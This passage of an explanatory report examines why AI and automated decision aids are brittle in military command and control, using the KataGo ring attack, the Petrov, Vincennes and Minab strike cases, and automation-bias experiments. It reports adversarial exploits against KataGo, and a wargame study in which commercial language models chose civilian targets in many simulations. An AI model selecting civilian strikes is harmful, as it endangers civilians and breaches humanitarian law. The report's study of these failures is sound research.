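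Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily teach a novice to defend against all of them, whereas the program learned each variation almost separately. They suspect self-play is the cause, because playing only against its own style does little to make a program explore others. The newest network they tested was from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to later versions of KataGo.

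#### How far the result applies to C2

An enemy can choose the conditions of use, as in the ring attack. The average loss then matters less than the worst loss the enemy can cause. In the jamming example, the worst loss is 40% for classifier A and 10% for classifier B, so a designer who expects jamming should choose B despite its worse test score.

The main reason for caution about the comparison is that a real enemy would seldom have a copy of the system to practise against. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Wang and colleagues set their opponent against two other strong Go programs that it had never played, it won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games. But a Go expert on the team learned the method by studying the opponent's games, then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. Enemies who capture a similar system,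 or watch one for long enough, might manage something comparable. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, although Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness, because it has few legal moves and the programs are so strong.

Go also provides the best-known evidence that learned systems can go beyond human experience. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move that went against centuries of conventional wisdom and that professionals later studied. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects such cases, argues that systems trained by reward can create new knowledge, not just recombine what they have seen. This is compatible with KataGo's losses, which came in ring positions that were easy for people but unfamiliar to the program. AlphaGo's move was new to people, but AlphaGo had practised the same game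 under the same rules. A C2 system trained in simulation might likewise find a plan that no staff officer would think of and then fail when an enemy does something the simulator left out.

### What language models change

A language model learns from text on almost every subject, so it can often interpret a situation for which nobody wrote a rule or collected examples. The London dispatch software of 1992 recorded a crew as busy only if the crew pressed the right buttons. If a crew radioed that they were still on a station platform with a second casualty and that their terminal had stopped working, a language model could infer that they were busy.

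This makes brittleness less obvious but does not remove it. A model may give a different answer when the same facts are worded differently. It may also state a detail that no report contained, such as the number of free beds at a hospital, as fluently as it repeats a real report. The training text is so broad that it is hard to tell whether a given situation lies outside it, whereas researchers could describe the kind of position that KataGo's self-play had neglected.

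Armed forces are already buying such systems. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists US contracts that include Thunderforge, a project to draft operational plans and orders and wargame them automatically. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises set in three regions to see how ordinary commercial language models would choose targets. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 acted as the nations involved and chose actions over many turns.

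All three models chose civilian targets in some cases, breaching the international humanitarian law principle that attackers must distinguish civilian from military objects. The breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. Drinkall also scored how much civilian harm the models would accept. The average score was 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the simulations, the average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

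In the missile battery's formula, somebody had to choose how much worse a wrongful shooting was than a successful attack. A language model comes with a trade-off of this kind already built in, and nobody on the staff that adopts it has chosen the trade-off or can read it. The difference between models therefore matters, and Drinkall concludes that selecting a model is in effect selecting a level of legal and moral risk.

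The rise over time is harder to interpret. The models may have become less careful as the record of the crisis grew longer, but a worsening crisis may also give any decision-maker more reason to accept harm. A test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed the rise. Drinkall does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave, or to compare the models' choices with correct answers, which such crises rarely have. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the rates are out of date.

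### Puzzle scores, games and C2

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how AI models cope with unfamiliar tasks. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. A high score would be evidence that a model can work out rules it has not seen before.

It would not establish competence in C2, where discovering rules by trial and error has limited use because a wrong move can do far more harm than in a puzzle. The crew of the missile battery, for example, cannot fire at an aircraft to find out what it is.

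Walsh and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 2021, before ARC-AGI-3 existed. They compared ten games and test environments common in AI research, from noughts and crosses to poker, with ten C2 processes, from planning air attacks to retargeting nuclear weapons. They rated each on ten sources of difficulty, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). The median game had 2.5 of the ten sources, and the median C2 process had nine. The table shows their ratings for Go, for the fast-moving strategy game StarCraft II, and for managing the sensors on an airborne early-warning aircraft.

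| Source of difficulty | Go | StarCraft II | Sensor management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pace of decisions | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Changing conditions | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Size of the problem | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to split into independent parts | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Shortage of data | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise and clutter | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Unpredictable results of actions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unclear goals | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing information | 0 | 2 | 2 |
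| High stakes | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Go is at least as hard as sensor management in pace, size and interconnectedness, the difficulties that computing power helps with most. But training data for sensor management is unrepresentative because the enemy's forces and the rules of engagement may change often, weather and jamming distort the signals, and testers can only partly simulate the enemy's electronic countermeasures. A program can practise a game under exactly the conditions it will meet, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly.

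ARC-AGI-3 would presumably score higher than Go for changing conditions, because each game has new rules, but it would still score 0 for stakes. It also lacks an enemy who studies the player's habits between games.

The ratings are rough. Only one officer rated each C2 process, so Walsh and colleagues could not check whether another would have agreed. Counting difficulties also doesn't show how badly a particular system would do, and they suspect that some difficulties make others worse. They suggest starting with C2 processes that have fewer of these difficulties, or giving AI only the suitable parts of a larger process. Trials on C2 tasks, such as the Air Force planning experiments covered later, are more direct evidence than any game.

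### What testing can still establish

The newest systems under consideration for C2 are agentic: they pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, use software tools and may keep a memory between tasks. In June 2026 the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current test methods are enough to fulfil such promises.

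A review of 240 documented testing practices found eight assumptions behind them, in four groups. Agentic systems weaken all eight. Testers assume that they can specify what a system might do, what inputs it will receive and what it will connect to. They also assume that its behaviour, its goals and the test evidence will stay stable, that results for separate components are informative about the whole system, and that a person can supervise it.

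An ambulance dispatch agent might choose for itself which databases to consult, so testers could not list its inputs in advance. If it remembered past shifts, it would change after passing its tests, even if nobody installed an update. Its errors could also build up, because each step uses the result of the one before. If each step were right 98% of the time, and errors were independent and never corrected, a 20-step task would come out right only 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>).

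Richard and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the inference from test results to the claim that a system is fit for use. Even when the results are accurate and the claim is clear, that inference holds only if the system and its conditions in the field match those in the test. This is the *P* and *Q* problem again, except that the system changes as well as its surroundings.

They conclude that the published record does not support broad claims about how whole agentic systems will behave. Testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature. For the dispatch agent, a health service might claim only that it works for routine calls in one division while vehicle positions are up to date. Testers would judge the whole sequence of steps, because a bad process can produce a good final answer, and would run each scenario many times to measure how much the results vary. Separate software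 would block any order outside fixed limits. The approval would lapse under stated conditions, such as a change in the agent's data sources, and a named person would be responsible for renewing it.

These proposals come from a literature review and expert interviews, and no C2 organisation has yet shown that the full set works. If the agent had not been tested on train crashes, the proposals would help the service know that a crash was outside the tested range, but the agent would be no better at handling one. Knowing the range is useful only if somebody recognises in time that a situation falls outside it. Richard and colleagues did not assess how well operators could do this, because it would take experiments with people.

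## What people add in new situations, and the data they lack

An operator usually notices that a situation is unfamiliar by comparing it with situations they know. What they can contribute therefore depends on their experience and on what the system shows them at the time.

### How experienced people decide

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders, who averaged 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. Klein had expected the commanders to compare at least two options before acting. The paper reports that they did this in fewer than 12% of 156 decisions. In about four out of five, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what usually works for it.

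Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. A commander who recognises a situation knows which signs to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what action is typical. In a clear case, the commander takes that action. If it might not suit the circumstances, the commander imagines carrying it out, adjusts it if they foresee a problem, and turns to another option only if no adjustment helps. Unlike a fixed-objective planner, a commander takes the first option that seems workable, which is faster but may miss a better one.

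Expectations let people detect novelty. An operator in the missile battery might recognise an aircraft as an airliner off its route and expect it to hold its height. If it dives instead, the operator has to look for another explanation.

In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was hotter and quieter than he would have expected from such a fire. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he did not know existed. Before he could explain what was wrong, he had changed the goal from putting out the fire to saving his crew.

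This evidence comes mostly from interviews after the event, and commanders may forget options they considered and dropped. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) ran a stricter test by asking chess players to think aloud, and found that the first move a player considered was usually much better than a random legal move. But chess has fixed rules and quick results, so the study cannot show how well recognition works when the situation is new.

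### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying the errors of intuitive judgement, while Klein studied its successes. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The signs the expert sees must be reliably related to what happens next, and the expert must have learned those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one.

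In a 1992 review, James Shanteau listed occupations whose experienced members perform well and others whose experienced members do not. He put photo interpreters in the first group and intelligence analysts in the second. A photo interpreter can often learn whether a shape was really a tank, but an analyst who predicts what a foreign government will do may wait years for an answer, and the government may change its plans in the meantime.

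Rare crises often fail both conditions. An ambulance dispatcher sees thousands of ordinary emergencies but may handle one train crash in a career. An enemy who adapts changes the patterns on purpose. Feedback can be missing even when an event is common. If the battery holds its fire and the aircraft flies away, the crew may never learn whether it was a lost airliner or a hostile aircraft that abandoned its attack. Exercises give more practice and faster feedback, but they contain only the patterns their writers thought of.

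People can still use parts of their experience in a new situation. Getting casualties off a train may be new to a dispatcher, but finding free crews and hospital beds is routine. According to the crisis research that Sharma and Pursiainen review, people improvise by drawing selectively on what they have done before and imagining other ways to act. The same research describes how a crisis narrows their attention and makes them less tolerant of complexity. Kahneman and Klein write that professionals who are skilled at one task often do not notice when they have moved on to one they have no skill in.

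### Three meanings of "insufficient data"

People who complain of insufficient data in C2 may mean any of three problems, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The first is a lack of current information. A report may never arrive, arrive too late or be out of date. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait. According to Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the troops had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. and left them after an "all clear" at about 9.38. The drone hit their command post about 20 minutes later. An Army review found that radar had not detected it and that no alarm had sounded. More experience would not have helped the soldiers detect the drone, although some of them told the Associated Press that commanders had ignored warnings that the building was vulnerable.

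Late information caused much of the damage in the London ambulance control room in 1992, where crews' status reports lagged behind what they were doing. Stale information is harder to spot, because an outdated record looks as complete as a current one. If only 1% of the fixed sites on a target list changed their use each year, about 96 out of 1,000 records would be wrong after ten years without checks (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 9.6%).

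The second problem is that too few comparable events have happened for anyone to build expertise. Better sensors don't help with this, because a crew might see every aircraft perfectly and still have no experience of a pilot trying to defect.

The third is too few recorded decisions to train or validate a decision aid. A log normally contains the order a commander gave and perhaps its result. It seldom contains the options the commander rejected, and it cannot contain what would have happened under one of them. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, attribute the shortage of published evaluations of complete planning systems to military secrecy and commercial restrictions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the evidence is missing or classified. The Air Force trials described later, which scored human planners, are among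 the published exceptions.

A shortage of past events and recorded decisions also limits machines, because training examples and fixed rules both depend on past experience. People have the advantage that they can draw on other fields and general knowledge, as language models now can to some extent, but nobody can check how well this works without test cases.

#### What a clean record can establish

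Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for how little a clean record may prove. If a system's true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials with no failures, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

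| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut 3/*n* is too high when *n* is small, so the first two rows use the exact formula. A failure rate of 1% would mean 100 errors in a campaign with 10,000 tracks to classify.

Both of the rule's assumptions are hard to meet. If testers made their 300 trials by slightly varying ten scenarios, and the system did much the same in every version of a scenario, they would have closer to ten independent trials, which would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Because of distribution shift, the limit also applies only to the conditions tested. If every aircraft in the trials had a working transponder, even many more trials without a failure would set no limit on the failure rate for aircraft without one.

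The same arithmetic applies to people. A duty officer who has handled 30 exercises without a serious error might still make serious errors in nearly 10% of such exercises, and few officers have handled even ten real crises.

### The satellite alarm of 1983

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet Union's satellite warning centre near Moscow. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warning to the satellites' software mistaking sunlight reflected off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

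Petrov explained his reasoning to David Hoffman of *The Washington Post* in 1999 and to the BBC in 2013. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Staff watching the satellite images saw no missiles, and ground radar had detected none, though missiles at that distance would still have been below its horizon. He told the BBC he was never completely sure that the alarm was false.

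The number of missiles was the most informative of these facts. Suppose an attack and a malfunction had seemed equally likely when the alarm sounded. If one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, and half of malfunctions would show so few, the chance of an attack falls from 50% to about 4% (0.02 ÷ 0.52). Software could do this calculation, but only if somebody had first thought to compare the warning with a plausible American plan. Petrov made that comparison because the warning did not fit what he expected.

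General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, described the false alarm publicly in the 1990s and credited Petrov with acting correctly. But Petrov's reasons are known only from his own testimony, most of which he gave more than 15 years after the alarm. He said that his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm, so there may be no written record from that night. The popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war is even less certain. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations argued that one officer could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because any launch decision needed confirmation from several warning systems.

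### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system combined and displayed radar tracks, but the crew decided what each track was and how to respond.

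Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's formal investigation, which examined the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. In the control room, however, crew members were reporting an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Shortly before the captain fired, the system recorded the aircraft at about 12,000 feet and climbing, while one operator reported it at about 7,800 feet and descending.

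The mistake began when the sailor responsible for identification saw a military code and attributed it to the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the code might have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the sailor had left the equipment pointed at the airport. The crew had warnings that Iran might attack over the holiday weekend and knew that F-14s were based there. They also remembered the frigate *Stark*, on which an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors the year before. Once they believed the track was an F-14, at least one of them appears to have unconsciously distorted later readings to fit. The investigation called this "scenario fulfillment".

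The error in altitude may have had another cause. In a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School (1992), Kristen Dotterway pointed out that the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data on the US aircraft instead of the airliner. The displays did not help, because an operator had to compare successive readings on a small screen to tell whether a track was climbing.

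Someone in the control room of the *Vincennes* suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged it. The commander of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, saw the same track and judged that it was no threat to his own ship. But the captain of the *Vincennes* had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also directing a gun battle, and the aircraft did not answer radio warnings. The Navy's findings call for some caution because it was investigating itself, but its central finding, that the tapes showed a climbing airliner, counted against its own crew.

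Petrov and the crew of the *Vincennes* each compared a report with the attack they expected. Petrov doubted his report because five missiles did not fit that expectation, while the crew accepted theirs because a reported F-14 leaving Bandar Abbas fit closely. People are better at noticing what does not fit when they have a detailed expectation that the facts can contradict, and when they are not already afraid of what is reported.

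Petrov and the captain also faced different risks in waiting. Petrov could wait for radar to confirm or contradict the satellites, though that would leave his government less time to respond. The captain believed that he might lose his ship if he waited. He had the seconds he needed to read the altitude again, but the recorded data was not easy enough to check during a fight.

### The school in Minab, 2026

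On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed at the school and an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

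The US government has not published its findings. As of June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Associated Press (2026) found no final accounting more than 120 days after the attack, though an official told its reporters that the military had known almost at once that the school's site had been hit. In October, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the internal report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what follows therefore comes from anonymous officials.

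#### The evidence for stale target data

The best-supported claim about the strike is that old target data contributed to it. *The New York Times* reported on 11 March that the military's preliminary finding was that the United States was responsible. According to that report, as relayed in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. On the same day, two sources gave a similar account in Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*.

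Satellite images independently support this. An analysis by *The Washington Post*, carried in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026), found that builders had added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school had been part of the military compound in 2013, so a record from that time would have been correct when it was made.

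At least one US intelligence analyst had noticed the change. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, analysts logged remarks about it in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, drawing on CNN, describes the same gap.

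The targeting software also carried warnings that some records were old. Commanders set these warnings aside to move quickly as the war began, according to CNN's sources, cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed ones largely unchecked. That order is reasonable if the danger is that a launcher will move, but the use of a fixed building can also change.

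CNN's sources describe commanders who knew that the data was old, while Bloomberg's sources, as reported in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, describe reviewers who were highly confident that the site was military. Both accounts could be true of different people in the process. Another report said that the satellite images used were seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with public imagery, in which a separate school was visible by the time those images were taken.

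Minab was not a fully unanticipated situation, because the designers of the targeting software had expected records to go out of date and had built alerts for it. The case is better evidence about what people need to judge well than about how they handle new situations, since reviewers who trusted the record had little information that could have made them doubt it.

#### Whether AI played a part

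The military used AI widely in the campaign. Senior officials said that it relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and supports decisions, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). This does not show what Maven did with this particular site.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the school strike and that human error was more likely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard the same from former military officials and others. They reasoned that a fixed compound would have come from a target list that analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the target again in the last day or two. If they had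 noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did.

Bloomberg's later investigation, which drew on more than two dozen current and former officials, gives AI a larger role. According to NDTV's account of it, the old record entered Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Some personnel expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

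These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The error in the record came from people, or from the databases they maintained, years before the strike. Until investigators publish their evidence, it remains unclear whether Maven's recommendation, or people's trust in it, made anyone less likely to find that error. None of the reporting establishes that AI independently chose to attack a school.

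Albergotti suggests that a machine might have caught the mistake with an internet search, and The Decoder describes a proposal to compare target lists automatically with public maps and send anomalies to a person. Palantir has reportedly since changed Maven to check again for facts that would disqualify a target. Recognising a school from images alone is harder. Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, but they are too old to describe the version used in 2026.

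One human check was weaker than before. Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. The rules did not require such a review.

### What the human advantage depends on

Reviewers add little when they all rely on the same record. Suppose each of four people would overlook a school on a recent image one time in five. If they examine the image separately, all four will miss it in only 0.16% of cases (0.2<sup>4</sup>). If all four look only at an old file that calls the site a military base, none of them can find the school, and a fifth reviewer of the same file would not help. Independence depends on where the evidence comes from, so adding one person who checks a public map may help more than adding another who reads the same file.

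The table sets out what each human contribution needs.

| What people add | Information | Time | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a familiar type | Accurate signs now, and many comparable cases in the past | Seconds | Useful, because a wrong recognition feels right |
| Noticing what does not fit | A contradicting fact that is easy to see | Enough to look twice | Essential if the main record is wrong |
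| Finding the right explanation | Knowledge of what else could produce the same signs | Often minutes or longer | Essential |
| Changing the goal | Knowledge of what the commander wants to achieve or protect | Seconds, if a safe alternative exists | Less important if the new action is safe either way |

Of the advantages people bring, the ability to change the goal depends least on data. The fire lieutenant could get his crew out without knowing about the basement, and Petrov could advise against treating the warning as an attack without knowing about the sunlight. Each had an option that would do limited harm if his doubts were wrong. The captain of the *Vincennes* believed he had no such option. At Minab the target was a fixed site that planners had selected in advance, and Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon special counsel, told Bloomberg that haste over such targets is different from haste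 under attack. Leaving the site off the first day's list until someone had looked at a recent image would probably have hindered the operation very little.

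## Why adding a human supervisor may not correct a brittle system

A person who approves or vetoes a brittle system's proposals helps only if they recognise a bad one. Several experiments suggest that people become worse at this after seeing the machine's answer.

### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around thunderstorms. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Their map could display winds, turbulence, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Ten pilots used each of three designs:

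- With sketching only, the pilot clicked on the navigation points along a proposed route, and the software worked out altitude, fuel and arrival time.
- With constraints on request, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the software for the shortest route within them.
- With automatic suggestions, the software also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem. That route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

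The software was brittle because it treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues chose one of their four cases, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose this weakness. Storms covered a wide area, and some rose higher than the aircraft could fly. The software suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that might grow and merge. If the pilot relaxed the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain, the software found a better route to the west.

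| Design | Chose the poor eastern route | Worked out routes of more than one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestions | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues wrote in their NASA report on the experiment that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route. The number rose from one pilot in a group of ten to four in another group of ten. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the pilots' choices in this case are weak evidence on their own. The researchers also recorded the pilots reasoning aloud as they worked, and those recordings are more informative.

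Nine of the ten pilots who received automatic suggestions also worked out an alternative, so blind trust does not explain the result. Several of them produced the western route but rejected it solely because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then took the eastern route because it was the only candidate left, without ever comparing the two routes as wholes. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen. The pilot who found the eastern route without help had built it one navigation point at a time, so he did not compare east with west either.

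### How early advice changes the assessment

The effect on assessment is clearest in another of the four cases, a flight from Portland with a line of storms ahead. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Of the 20 who could get a computed route, 18 took it, even though it passed close to the forecast storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six stayed farther north. The difference is too large to attribute to chance.

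Layton and colleagues traced the difference to what the pilots had looked at. Pilots who sketched a route had to zoom in at the point where the aircraft could either turn towards its destination or carry on past the storm. The enlarged map showed how close the earlier turn came to the bad weather, which led pilots to ask what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. Most pilots with a computed route viewed it whole on a national map, checked the time and fuel, and accepted it, taking the storm's future position as known.

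A supervisor in this position may check the advice conscientiously and still miss the error, because the supervisor has already seen the advice and it affects which questions seem worth asking. The computed route happened to be acceptable in the Portland case, but when pilots carried this way of checking over to the San Antonio case, they had no reason to doubt the gap between the two storms.

Another NASA report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. In 1997, Smith, McCoy and Layton drew on both professions and concluded that receiving a recommendation early in their own evaluation can influence how people assess the situation and compare the options.

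Pilots who sketched their own routes without computed advice also made poor choices. On a flight from Oakland, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and arriving about eight minutes later. Only one of the 20 pilots with access to computed routes did the same. Three of the sketching pilots had never displayed the winds. In the San Antonio case, one sketching pilot went east around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the simple rule that designers should automate less to keep people involved. They suggested that the software could show the best route in each direction, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. But they warned that pilots might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one.

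### Software that criticises instead of proposing

Another way to avoid influencing users' assessments is to let them work first. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020; first published in 1996) compared two versions of a program that helped medical technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood. The first version completed parts of the analysis on request. With the second, the technologists did the analysis themselves while the program monitored and criticised their work. The 32 technologists made 29% more errors with the first version.

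That comparison alone cannot show whether criticism is better than no help. In a separate experiment, described in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues found that technologists with a critiquing program misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than a group without decision support.

Part of the advantage probably comes from technologists working through the evidence before they see an objection. They then have their own reasons for an answer and can weigh the objection against them. Similarly, an operator in the missile battery described earlier could enter an identification before the display showed the software's label. If the two differed, the crew would know to look again.

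A critic is also brittle, because it can only flag mistakes that its designers or training data covered. In a new situation it may flag a sound decision or miss a bad one, and users may take the lack of a warning for approval. The person must also do some of the work before the critic can check it. A dispatcher planning cover for the next shift may have time for that, but a battery crew with a minute to decide may not.

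### Relying on the machine and losing practice

Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. A person may miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or act on a machine's report despite contrary evidence. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both errors among students doing a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

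Professional experience does not remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (*Automation Bias*, 1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. All the pilots who received it eventually shut the engine down, and about two-thirds of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. As on the *Vincennes*, people's belief about what was happening seems to have changed what they thought they had seen.

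Supervisors can also lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. People who had worked under full automation understood the situation less well than those who had made the decisions themselves, and took longer to decide after the failure. They had seen the same information but had not needed to work out what it meant. *Human Automation Teaming* describes how, in practice, designers add people to oversee brittle automation, and those people are usually out of the loop when they have to take over a problem it cannot solve.

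The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising an automated system is hard. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the operator with the rest, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to take over when something goes wrong, which calls for more skill than routine operation. But skill depends on practice, and automation takes away most of the operator's practice. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant may cope well only because they learned to run it by hand, and that their successors will not have that experience.

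Some of this effect would appear even if nobody's skill declined. Suppose an operator errs in 2% of routine cases and 30% of hard ones, and 5% of cases are hard. The operator's overall error rate is 3.4% (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30). If a machine takes over all the routine cases, the operator's error rate rises to 30% with no change in ability. Any loss of skill from lack of practice would raise it further.

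Some direct evidence of lost skill now exists, though it comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may account for part of the drop. But if the drop reflects a real loss of skill, it developed within months among doctors who had done thousands of examinations.

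Practice without the machine is an obvious remedy, and commanders can schedule it, although it takes time and exercises cannot cover every surprise.

### When a supervised machine does worse than a person alone

Suppose a machine's advice is wrong in 60% of new situations. The supervisor corrects half of those errors but also wrongly overrides 10% of the good advice. The resulting error rate is:

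0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

The supervisor has prevented some errors, because the machine alone would have been wrong 60% of the time. But if the same person would be wrong only 25% of the time without the machine's advice, the organisation would have done better to switch the machine off.

Someone who is right in 75% of cases without the machine's advice would, on average, also be right in about 75% of the cases where the machine was wrong, provided those cases were no harder than the rest. With the advice, the same person catches only 50% of the machine's errors. The difference is due to the influence of the advice, the same kind of influence that Layton and colleagues observed.

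If the advice is wrong with probability *q*, and the supervisor corrects a share *c* of the errors and overrides a share *w* of the good advice, then the supervised system's error rate is *q*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*w*. The table keeps *c* at 50%, *w* at 10% and the unaided person's error rate at 25%, and varies only the quality of the advice.

| Advice is wrong in | Machine alone | Person alone | Machine with supervisor |
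|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases | 5% | 25% | 12% |
| 25% of cases | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 60% of cases | 60% | 25% | 34% |

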